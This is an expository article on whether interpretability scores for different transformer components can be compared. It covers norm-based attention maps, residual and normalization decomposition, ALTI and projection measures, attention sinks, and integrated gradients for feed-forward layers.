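# Commensurability of explanations across different neural network components

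## What does it mean to compare explanations of different components?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information between the words of a text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each word separately, with addition and rescaling steps in between. Interpretability research tries to explain how such a network arrives at its output. One branch is component attribution, which *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as the study of how internal components, such as neurons or layers, contribute to a model's behavior. It typically gives each component a score, and researchers routinely rank and add these scores across components of different types. Doing so makes sense only if the scores are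 commensurable, meaning that they measure the same quantity from the same zero point and on the same scale.

Suppose an interpretability tool gives one attention head a score of 0.4 for some prediction, and gives the feed-forward network of the same layer 0.2. Was the head twice as important? That depends on how the tool arrives at its numbers, and one can follow this through for real software. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, describe an interactive viewer that displays such scores for the open models GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. They use a scoring rule that Ferrando and Voita (2024) set out in *Information Flow Routes*. Wherever the model adds vectors into a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the rule gives each vector a share according to its closeness to that sum:

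$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}, \qquad \text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\right)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.

A transformer layer contains two such sums. In the first, the model adds the outputs of all the attention heads to the vector that entered the layer. In the second, it adds the output of the feed-forward network to the result. So the head's 0.4 is a share of one sum and the feed-forward network's 0.2 is a share of another. The second sum has only two terms, which means that 0.2 for the feed-forward network leaves 0.8 for everything that came before it, the head's output included. If shares multiply, the head supplied 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the layer's final vector and was 1.6 times as important as the feed-forward network, not twice. (Whether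 shares do multiply is a further assumption.)

The size of the components also affects the comparison. Ferrando and Voita found that feed-forward blocks generally score higher than attention heads, as they expected, because a head is only a small part of an attention block while the feed-forward block stays whole. They suggest that one could use separate cut-off thresholds for the two, though they did not test this. Needing separate thresholds is a fairly clear sign that the scores for heads and feed-forward blocks are on different scales.

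### The parts of a transformer layer

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design with $d = 512$. The formulas below leave out a few constant bias terms.

An attention head first computes a weight for each pair of tokens $i$ and $j$:

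$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ hold learned numbers, $d_k$ is the width of the head (64 in the original model), and the softmax function turns the raw scores for token $i$ into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$, and adds up the results using those weights:

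$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Vaswani and colleagues wrote this last step differently. They joined the outputs of eight heads end to end and multiplied the resulting vector by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its block, and adding the results gives exactly the same output. The output of an attention block is therefore a sum over its heads, which justifies giving each head its own output vector and score.

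The feed-forward network, often abbreviated MLP, is a pair of matrices with a nonlinear function $g$ between them:

$$\text{FF}(x_i) = g(x_i W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2$$

In the original model, $g$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. BERT, a widely studied model from 2018, uses a smoother curve. Each number in the middle of the network (2,048 in the original) is a neuron.

Two humbler operations complete the layer. The residual connection adds a component's output to its input, $x + f(x)$, so that the old vector survives next to the new information. Layer normalization brings a vector to a standard size:

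$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{s(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Some models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction of the mean.

The components of a transformer layer perform different kinds of operations. Only attention mixes tokens. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, but the vector at that position is already a blend of several tokens, and a nonlinear function can change the proportions of the blend. Normalization only rescales the vector, but its divisor $s(x)$ depends on the whole vector, so the effect of any one ingredient depends on all the others. The residual connection copies its input. The question "which token did this come from?" therefore has an obvious meaning for an attention head but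 takes considerable work to define for a feed-forward network. An explanation can hardly leave out the feed-forward networks, since they hold about two-thirds of a layer's parameters in typical models such as BERT and GPT, according to *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023).

### Normalization before or after the addition

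Elhage and colleagues define each token's residual stream as the sum of its embedding (the token's starting vector) and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream at position $j$ is $X_j = \sum_k c_{kj}$, with one term for each component. Most component scores depend on this formula. Elhage and colleagues derived it while studying very small models, with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, and they left out normalization. Whether it holds for a full-size model depends on where the designers put the normalization.

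In the original transformer and in BERT, normalization follows the residual addition (post-norm). In GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and the Llama models, it is applied to the input of each component, inside the residual branch (pre-norm), and one final normalization precedes the output. According to *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a post-norm model has large gradients near its output at the start of training and needs a warm-up period with small learning rates, whereas a pre-norm model can do without one. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) calls pre-norm the modern standard, though it argues for a return to post-norm. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, named a third arrangement, which normalizes both the input and the output of each component. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use it, as does Gemma 3 according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer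 Normalization* (2025).

| Design | Update of the vector | Examples | Growth of the stream's variance with depth, per Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $\text{LN}(x + f(x))$ | original transformer, BERT | mostly constant |
| Pre-norm | $x + f(\text{LN}(x))$ | GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Llama 3 | exponential |
| Peri-norm | $x + \text{LN}(f(\text{LN}(x)))$ | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 | roughly linear |

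In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the residual stream before the final normalization, so up to that point the stream is exactly the sum of the component outputs. In a post-norm model, every normalization rescales everything accumulated so far. BERT-base, which is post-norm, has 12 layers with two normalizations each, so the output of its first attention block passes through all 24. A method that relies on the plain sum needs changes before it can be applied to a post-norm model.

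Pre-norm creates its own problem for comparing layers, because the stream grows with depth. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and found that in pre-norm models, the stream's variance grows linearly with depth at the start of training but exponentially once training is under way. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes the stream's length as growing by orders of magnitude with depth. It also reports that the normalization weights $\gamma$ vary systematically with depth across 16 language models. In Llama 2 7B, the average weight at the entrance to the feed-forward network rises almost steadily from layer to layer. The same output vector therefore has a smaller relative effect on a long stream than on a short one, and the later components that read it amplify it by different amounts.

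Some recent models drop the plain residual connection altogether. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with four parallel streams, which learned matrices mix afresh at each step depending on the token. The general update, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) gives it, is

$$x_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\, x_l + H_{\text{post}}^\top F_l(H_{\text{pre}}\, x_l)$$

where $x_l$ now holds all the streams and $F_l$ is the layer. Another proposal, from the Kimi team, replaces the sum with an attention step over the outputs of earlier layers. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), their motive was that each layer's share of a growing sum shrinks. In models like these the residual connection no longer copies. *Ablate and Rescue* notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

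### Three shared formats

Researchers mostly translate components into one of three formats. Tufanov and colleagues put all three on one screen.

An attention map is a table with one row and one column per token. Cell $(i, j)$ shows how strongly token $j$ contributed to the new vector of token $i$. The simplest maps use the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, but these don't reflect how the value and output matrices change each vector. Later work therefore uses the length of the whole term $\alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ (norm-based analysis) and has extended the idea to the other parts of the layer. These maps show which tokens information came from, but not what the information was.

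A vocabulary reading shows which words a component promotes or suppresses, but not which input tokens were responsible. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. A vocabulary reading applies the same matrix to an intermediate vector, a technique known as the logit lens, or to the output of a single component.

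The third format is a single number per component, such as the 0.4 and the 0.2 above. It discards both source and content, but it lets researchers rank thousands of components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a typical case, ranks the attention heads and feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by their scores, then removes or restores the top-ranked ones step by step and measures how the model's confidence changes. A ranking that includes both heads and neurons assumes that a given score means the same thing for both.

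### Four conditions for a fair comparison

Twenty degrees Celsius is warmer than ten degrees but not twice as warm, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Comparisons between the scores of different components can be wrong for the same reason, and for a few others.

To be comparable, explanations of different components must measure the same quantity. In Tufanov and colleagues' viewer, a head's attention weights for a token always sum to 1, while its contributions sum to the head's overall importance. A value of 0.4 on the attention map therefore means something different from 0.4 on the contribution map, even for the same head and the same two tokens.

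Scores for different components must have the same zero point to be comparable. Many methods compare the actual input with a baseline, an artificial input that stands for the absence of information. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) scores contributions inside BERT against two baselines. With a vector of zeros as the baseline, a token can get credit for contributing to its own new vector. That credit is always zero if the baseline is the token's own current vector, whatever the model computed, so *LIG* has to estimate the missing value another way.

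Explanations of different components can be compared only if their measurements are on the same scale. For example, an output vector of length 10 is half as long as a residual stream vector of length 20 but a hundredth as long as one of length 1,000. This problem predates the study of transformers. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), a study of which parts of an image-recognition network can be deleted, found that raw scores systematically favor particular layers. One scoring rule ranked early layers too high, and another ranked middle layers too high. One rule's raw scores were good for comparisons within a layer but nearly useless for comparisons between layers. Their correlation with a reference ranking was between 0.63 and 0.95 within each of the first seven layers, but only 0.14 across all layers. Rescaling the scores layer by layer raised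 the correlation across all layers to 0.73.

Finally, the parts must add up to the whole, a property known as completeness. Nonlinear functions break this property. For example, ReLU turns the sum of 3 and −2 into 1, but turns the two inputs separately into 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Kobayashi and colleagues say that earlier norm-based studies left out the feed-forward network because of this inequality, $g(\sum_j z_j) \neq \sum_j g(z_j)$.

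Not every comparison needs all four. A common quantity and a common scale are usually enough to rank one head above another in the same layer. Saying that one head is "twice as important" also requires the zero point, and comparing twelve heads together with one feed-forward network also requires parts whose values can be added.

The usual way to make scores comparable is to divide them by their total. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), which scores attention heads, states that its scores are comparable within a given example because the contributions are normalized. Suzuki and colleagues also normalize, to compare attention with the feed-forward stage, but their attention scores sum to 1 over source tokens and their feed-forward scores sum to 1 over heads. This is enough for multiplying the two scores along each path through a layer, as they do next, but it would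 not justify comparing an attention score of 0.4 with a feed-forward score of 0.2, since the first is a share among tokens and the second is a share among heads.

Scoring components in the same unit is not enough to make their explanations comparable. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) breaks both attention and feed-forward blocks into single channels to put them "on the same footing", and scores each channel by what it adds directly to the output. In one model, the later half of the layers contributed about twice as much directly as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, compared with 29 percent for the earlier half.

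### Why researchers want one format

Researchers compare explanations of different components partly because a large model has too many components to inspect them all. Tufanov and colleagues observe that such a model has thousands of attention heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons. A common score helps researchers decide which to inspect first. A rough ranking may be good enough for this, provided it does not systematically place one type of component too low.

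Kobayashi and colleagues make the fullest case for drawing every component as an attention map. They argue that attention occurs throughout the architecture, so if the neighboring components can be viewed through the same "semi-transparent window", the maps together cover all of the model's internal processing. Relations between tokens are also easier for people to grasp than vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Explanations of a model's predictions mostly concern the influence of input tokens, and maps refined in this way tend to estimate that influence better than, for example, gradient-based methods.

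These are good reasons for drawing the maps, but they are only partly relevant to comparing them. Coverage and familiarity make a display more useful. Only the last reason concerns accuracy, and it applies to the scores for input tokens, not to a comparison between an attention head and a feed-forward network.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) object in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that researchers use separate tools, each with its own assumptions, to find which components feed which, how those connections form a route to the answer, and which input tokens drove it. Even within one family of methods, different rules for passing credit backward through the network give different scores, and nothing in the scores shows which rule is right. Chen and colleagues see "no common quantity" between a method that scores tokens and one that scores components. They exempt experiments that overwrite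 part of the model's computation and record the effect, because that effect has a causal meaning, but these experiments require a specially designed contrasting prompt, and not every prompt allows one. They instead write attention and feed-forward networks in a single form and derive all the scores from it.

This is a stricter demand than the one in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, which calls for a unified view of scores for input features, training data and components because the methods share core techniques. Methods that share a technique can still report their results in different units.

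## How are attention, residual connections and normalization put into one attention map?

Attention multiplies each token's vector by a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and adds the results. These vectors differ in length, so a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 adds less to the sum than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 10. Therefore, even though each row in a map of raw attention weights sums to 1, a weight of 0.6 for token 7 in the row for token 3 doesn't mean that 60 percent of token 3's new vector came from token 7.

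### Attention weights and vector lengths

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, introduced norm-based analysis, which takes both factors into account. They write $f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O$ for the vector that a head makes from a token before weighting it, where $b_V$ is one of the constant bias terms. The head's output is then

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

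and the contribution of token $j$ is the length of its term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. Because the weight is a positive number, the contribution equals the weight times the length of $f(x_j)$.

To see how much the second factor, vector length, matters, Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages, averaging 122 tokens, through BERT-base, which has 12 heads in each layer. BERT's input format puts a classification token at the start of each passage and a separator token after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that the separators attract very large attention weights, yet changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions of missing words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that large weights tended to fall on short vectors, which may explain this result. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token and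 −0.25 for periods and commas, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. The lengths also varied widely. In an average head, their standard deviation was 22 percent of their mean, and in one head of layer 2 they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. When weight and length were multiplied, the contributions of the special tokens and punctuation were generally small.

Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), while the attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mostly through vector length, which a map of attention weights doesn't show.

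To test which map is better, Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution, and checked the pick against word pairs marked by human annotators. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with contributions, averaged over five training runs. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent.

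Lengths improved the comparison of tokens within a layer, but they were a less reliable guide to which layer to look at. The figures above are for the English word entering the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation, and there the layer with the largest average contribution also had the lowest error rate. When aligning the English word that the decoder was about to produce, the layer with the largest contribution had an error rate of 83.0 percent, far worse than the average layer (62.9) or the best one (41.4).

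### Attention sinks

Later language models show the same cancellation at the first token of the text. This token often receives a large part of the attention even when it has little meaning, and is then called an attention sink. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's vector in the residual stream is very long, but the key and value vectors that attention heads make from it are much shorter than those of other tokens. The token still receives much attention because its key lies at a small angle to the other tokens' queries. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compares the length of the sink's value vector with that of a typical one in the same head, and reports a median ratio between 0.05 and 0.30 in every model tested.

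One of the longest vectors in the model produces some of the shortest values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the first part of this process to normalization. In a pre-norm model, a few very large entries of the token's vector, sometimes in the thousands, determine the divisor. After the division, these entries have a moderate size and all the others are close to zero, so every token of this kind ends up with nearly the same sparse vector. The length of a token's vector in the residual stream is therefore a poor guide to what the token contributes to other tokens.

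A sink with a short value vector limits the length of a head's output, because the output cannot be longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths. If a sink has 90 percent of the weight and a value of length 0.1, and the other values have length 1, the output is at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 long. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this argument to explain why attending to short value vectors leaves a token's residual vector almost unchanged. Researchers disagree about why models learn to do this. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) lists two common explanations: sinks let a head do nothing even though its weights must sum to 1, or they keep deep models from blending their tokens too much.

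Deleting the sink's column is not always the right way to repair a map of attention weights, because some sinks have long value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a sink can dominate the head's output at many positions. Distinguishing these sinks from ones with short value vectors requires measuring the vectors' lengths.

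### Adding the residual connection and normalization

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the method from attention heads to the whole attention block, which in BERT consists of the heads, the residual connection and a layer normalization. They write the block's output as a sum of vectors, one per input token, and then take the length of each vector.

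The first step is to add up the heads. Token $j$'s contribution to token $i$ through all $H$ heads is

$$a_{ij} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, f^{h}(x_j)$$

The term "norm-based contribution" can refer to different calculations. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors and then take the length of the total. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) takes the length in each head and averages the results. If one head adds (5, 0) from a token and another adds (−5, 0) from the same token, the first procedure gives 0 and the second gives 5.

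Next comes the residual connection. The old vector $x_i$ belongs to token $i$ itself, so it goes into the diagonal cell of the map, together with whatever the token contributed to itself through attention. The input to the normalization is now

$$y = \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij} + (a_{ii} + x_i)$$

The third step, layer normalization, looks harder, because the mean $m(y)$ and the standard deviation $s(y)$ depend on the whole vector. The mean is no obstacle, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The standard deviation does not split up in this way. But it is a single number, and one can simply take its value from the actual run of the model. With $y = \sum_j y_j$, this gives what Kobayashi and colleagues call the "distributive law" of layer normalization:

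$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

Every part has its own mean subtracted, but all parts share the divisor $s(y)$ of the total. Applied to the attention block, the law gives

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} g_y(a_{ij}) + g_y(a_{ii} + x_i) + \beta$$

and the map's cell $(i, j)$ is the length of the corresponding term.

Apart from a constant bias that Kobayashi and colleagues leave out, the terms in this formula add up exactly to the output vector. Treating the divisor $s(y)$ as a constant (frozen normalization) is therefore exact for decomposing a given output, but it can't be used to predict exactly how the output would change if one of the parts were different, because $s(y)$ would change too.

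Freezing the divisor also doesn't affect the shares within a row. Every term in the row has the same divisor, so it cancels when one length is divided by another. Normalization can change the shares only through the learned weights $\gamma$, which scale some entries of the vector more than others, or through the subtraction of the means.

In a pre-norm model, which normalizes before the heads mix tokens, this third step is unnecessary within the attention block. The output is $x_i + \sum_j \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h f^h(\text{LN}(x_j))$. The frozen divisor is needed only to split a token's vector further, into the contributions of the components that produced it. The speech models Mohebbi and colleagues studied are pre-norm, whereas all the models in the next comparison are post-norm.

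### Five mixing ratios for one model

Kobayashi and colleagues used their formula to ask how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. They defined the context-mixing ratio as

$$r_i = \frac{\left\|\sum_{j \neq i} g_y(a_{ij})\right\|}{\left\|\sum_{j \neq i} g_y(a_{ij})\right\| + \left\|g_y(a_{ii} + x_i)\right\|}$$

A ratio of 100 percent means that everything came from the context, and 0 percent means that the token kept only its own information. They computed the ratio in five ways for each model, on the same Wikipedia passages as before but with some of the words masked. The averages over all tokens and layers are as follows, with the lowest and highest values in parentheses. (RoBERTa is a model with the same design as BERT but different training.)

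| What the ratio covers | How it measures contribution | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | weights | 97.1% (45.0–100.0) | 95.8% (3.8–100.0) |
| Attention | lengths | 85.2% (4.9–100.0) | 84.4% (13.8–100.0) |
| Attention and residual | weights, with half of the total assigned to the residual | 48.6% (22.5–50.0) | 47.9% (1.9–50.0) |
| Attention and residual | lengths | 22.3% (2.0–65.7) | 19.6% (1.8–69.9) |
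| Attention, residual and normalization | lengths | 18.8% (1.3–61.3) | 16.2% (1.5–73.4) |

The context's share falls from 97 percent to 19 percent across the rows, although the model is the same in each. Most of the difference comes from the residual connection. The third row adds little information because it assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which halves the first row's figure regardless of the model. With measured vector lengths, the context's share is less than half the third row's figure, so the residual vector is much longer than the assumption implies.

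The low ratio is stable for models of this size. Across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, it averaged 17.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4. On three other collections of text, BERT-base's ratio was between 18.3 and 18.6 percent. The ratio fell with model size, from 37.3 percent in the two-layer BERT-tiny to 14.9 percent in the 24-layer BERT-large. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, it was 19 to 30 percent for masked words, where one would expect more use of context, compared with 15 to 20 percent overall.

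Kobayashi and colleagues' explanation of why attention's output is so short is less well supported. They estimated how much the value and output matrices stretch or shrink a random vector. The factor was 0.88 for BERT-base and 1.86 for BERT-tiny, which fits the difference in their mixing ratios. But it was 1.30 for RoBERTa-base, which has a lower mixing ratio than BERT-base. Since RoBERTa-base's matrices lengthen vectors on average, something else must be shortening its attention output. Their second explanation, that heads put much of their weight on short vectors, may account for it.

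The effect of normalization also varies between models. It lowered the ratio by 3.5 percentage points in BERT-base, a drop that Kobayashi and colleagues attribute to the weights $\gamma$, but by only 0.1 points in RoBERTa-large. The relation between the ratio and word frequency was the least stable result. In BERT-base, common words took in more context than rare ones, but the reverse was true in three of the smaller models.

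*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) disputes the conclusion that BERT mainly preserves its tokens. It argues that the residual vector dominates the ratio but already contains a lot of context from the layers below. This is a fair objection to reading a ratio of 19 percent as meaning that 81 percent of the result is about the original word. The ratio means only that one attention block adds a fairly short vector to a long one.

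The ratio also can't be calculated from the map. Its numerator is the length of the sum of all the other tokens' vectors, whereas the map gives the length of each token's vector separately. If the other tokens' vectors partly cancel, their cells will add up to more than the numerator, and the map will seem to show more mixing than the ratio does.

### From a vector to a single number

Norm-based analysis splits the output exactly into a sum of vectors, but its last step takes the lengths of those vectors, which do not add up to the output. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (10, 0), (−9, 0) and (0, 2), which sum to (1, 2). Their lengths are 10, 9 and 2, which total 21, so the third token gets 2/21, or 9.5 percent, of the credit. But the first two vectors almost cancel, and the output points mostly in the third token's direction.

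One alternative is to measure how far each part reaches along the output vector. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, used this measure, a projection, to divide BERT's vectors among types of component:

$$\mu(z_j, y) = \frac{z_j \cdot y}{\|y\|^2}$$

These shares always add up to 1, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. In the example, the third token gets (0 × 1 + 2 × 2)/5, or 80 percent. The other two get 200 percent and −180 percent, which are correct as terms of a sum but hard to interpret as shares.

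Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed a third measure as part of their method ALTI. It is the proximity rule that Ferrando and Voita later applied to heads and feed-forward blocks. ALTI uses it to divide the credit among the token parts that Kobayashi and colleagues derived. A part gets more credit the closer it lies to the output $y$, and none once its distance from $y$ reaches $\|y\|_1$. In the example, $\|y\|_1$ is 3 and the three parts are at distances 11, 12 and 1 from the output, so the third gets all the credit.

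| Part | Share by length | Share by projection | Share by ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 47.6% | 200% | 0% |
| (−9, 0) | 42.9% | −180% | 0% |
| (0, 2) | 9.5% | 80% | 100% |

Length isn't necessarily wrong in this example, because it measures how far the output would move if a part were removed and nothing else changed. Without the first token's part, the output would move from (1, 2) to (−9, 2), a distance of 10, which is exactly the part's length. Projection measures how much of the actual output the part accounts for. A token whose part cancels against another's is therefore important by length but may not be by projection.

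A zero in ALTI can mean that a token contributed nothing, worked against the output, or overshot it. A token's part can get zero whether it points broadly toward the output or away from it. Even a part that points in exactly the same direction as the output gets zero if it is twice as long, because it is then as far from the output as the origin is.

The choice of measure also affects the mixing ratio. Suppose the third part belongs to the token itself and the first two to its context. The context vectors sum to (1, 0), which has length 1, so the ratio defined by Kobayashi and colleagues is 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent. Adding the lengths of the two context vectors instead gives 19/21, or 90 percent.

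### Evidence for length and for distance

Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for preferring distance to length. First, vectors of different tokens in these models tend to point in similar directions, but the parts that add up to them are spread more widely, especially in the first layers, so the parts' directions carry information that length doesn't capture. Second, a few entries of the vectors are much larger than the rest, and the usual length formula gives them even more influence by squaring every entry, so ALTI uses sums of absolute values instead.

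They then compared the two measures by removing important tokens from the text. For each measure, they computed a map for every layer, multiplied the maps together to get one score per input token, and removed the highest-scoring tokens. Both measures used Euclidean length here, so that only the principle differed. If the scores are good, the model's confidence in its answer should fall sharply. For BERT on short movie reviews, it fell by 0.300 with distance and by 0.134 with length. In the reverse test, the model saw only the highest-scoring tokens, so a smaller fall is better. Confidence fell by 0.045 with distance and by 0.180 with length. Distance did better in both tests for all three models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on all four datasets.

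That is strong evidence about ranking input tokens for a whole model. It is weaker evidence about the individual cells of a single layer's map, since the test only measures the product of all the layers. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* examined both levels, using sentences in which one cue word determines the correct form of another word. For example, in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". The paper masked the verb and calculated how much credit each method gave to the cue word.

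They made two comparisons for BERT. The first tested, layer by layer, whether a method gives the cue word more credit in layers where the masked word's vector contains clearer information about singular and plural. The second tested whether a method's scores for the whole model agree with the loss of confidence when each word is blanked out. The numbers are rank correlations for BERT before any fine-tuning on the task.

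| Method | Layer by layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Lengths, attention only | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Lengths, attention and residual | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Lengths, attention, residual and normalization | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Value Zeroing, the paper's proposed method, sets one token's value vectors to zero, recomputes the layer (including its feed-forward network), and measures how much the output vector's direction changes.

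For the whole model, ALTI did better than lengths computed over the same scope, as Ferrando and colleagues had found. Layer by layer it did no better, although those correlations are rough because there are only 12 layers. Surprisingly, the lengths did best when they covered attention alone. Adding the residual connection made the map a more complete account of the block but worse at identifying the cue word. One likely reason is that the experimenters rescaled each row to sum to 1, so a long residual vector lowers the scores of all the other tokens, by a different amount in each layer. Someone who only wants to know which context word mattered most at one position may be better off leaving out the diagonal.

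These comparisons left out projection and covered only BERT-family models on classification or grammar tasks. The best correlation with the blanking test was only 0.26.

### What the map leaves out

Each cell of the finished map is one positive number, so it can't show the direction of a contribution. Two tokens with equal cells may have added very different or even opposite information. For example, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* reports that the short value vectors of attention sinks point slightly away from those of other tokens, which are roughly perpendicular to each other or point in similar directions. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, therefore report two numbers for each part, its relative length and the cosine of its angle to the total. They also warn against generalizing from one model. In their translation models, such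 measurements sometimes varied more between training runs for the same language pair than between models for different translation tasks.

Kobayashi and colleagues leave biases out of the map because a constant gives no information about how tokens interact, which is reasonable for their purpose. But Mickus and colleagues found that biases make up as much as 23 percent of BERT-base's final vector by projection, compared with 4.5 percent for the token's original embedding.

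Methods also differ in what they treat as a bias. Since a head's attention weights sum to 1, the value bias $b_V$ adds the same vector to the output whatever the head attends to. Kobayashi and colleagues include it in $f(x)$, which credits it to the tokens in proportion to their weights, while Mickus and colleagues group it with the biases. Similarly, one method removes the layer-normalization means from each token's part, while the other collects them in the bias term. Token shares from the two methods would therefore differ even if both used the same measure of size.

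Finally, a token can influence the output without adding anything to it, for example by changing the divisor used in normalization. If a token's part doubles the standard deviation of the sum, normalization halves all the other parts. The map shows the other parts at their reduced lengths, but no cell shows which token reduced them. Mickus and colleagues call this dependence between terms the most important limitation of their own additive decomposition.

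The other way is through the attention weights, which the map also takes as given. Suppose a sink receives 90 percent of a head's attention and has a value vector close to zero. Its cell in the map will be near zero. But without the sink, the softmax would distribute its weight among the remaining tokens, making each of their contributions ten times as large. Value Zeroing also misses this effect, because it deliberately keeps the attention weights unchanged.

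## How can a feed-forward or recurrent layer be drawn as an attention map?

A feed-forward network can change which token contributes most to the vector it receives, even though it never mixes tokens. Suppose token A has contributed (4, 0) to the vector and token B has contributed (0, 3), so A's contribution is larger. A layer that multiplies the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 2 turns these contributions into (0.4, 0) and (0, 6), making B's larger.

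This layer is linear, so the separately transformed parts still add up to the output. In a real feed-forward network, this no longer holds after a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU. Extending the map past this point requires a rule for dividing the activation's output among the tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues used integrated gradients for this in their study of feed-forward blocks.

### Integrated gradients

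Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to divide a model's output among its inputs. The method compares the actual input $x$ with a baseline $b$ and moves from one to the other in a straight line. Along the way it records how fast the output $f$ changes with each input, and it adds up the results:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{b + t(x-b)} dt$$

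The credits always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. Because they explain the difference between the outputs for $x$ and the baseline $b$, changing the baseline generally changes the credits.

Kobayashi and colleagues start from the vectors that norm-based analysis assigns to each token at the end of the attention block, and multiply each vector by the first feed-forward matrix, $W_1$. This step is linear, so the input $s$ to each neuron $k$ is exactly the sum of one number $p_j$ from each token $j$ and one from the biases. They then use integrated gradients, with a baseline of zeros, to divide each neuron's output among these numbers. The usual activation functions map zero to zero, so the shares add up to the whole output. Finally, they collect token $j$'s shares from all the neurons into one vector, multiply it by the second matrix, $W_2$, and use the length of the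 result as the new cell of the map.

The integral has a simple solution here, because all the numbers enter the activation function $g$ through the same sum:

$$\text{IG}_j = p_j \cdot \frac{g(s)}{s}$$

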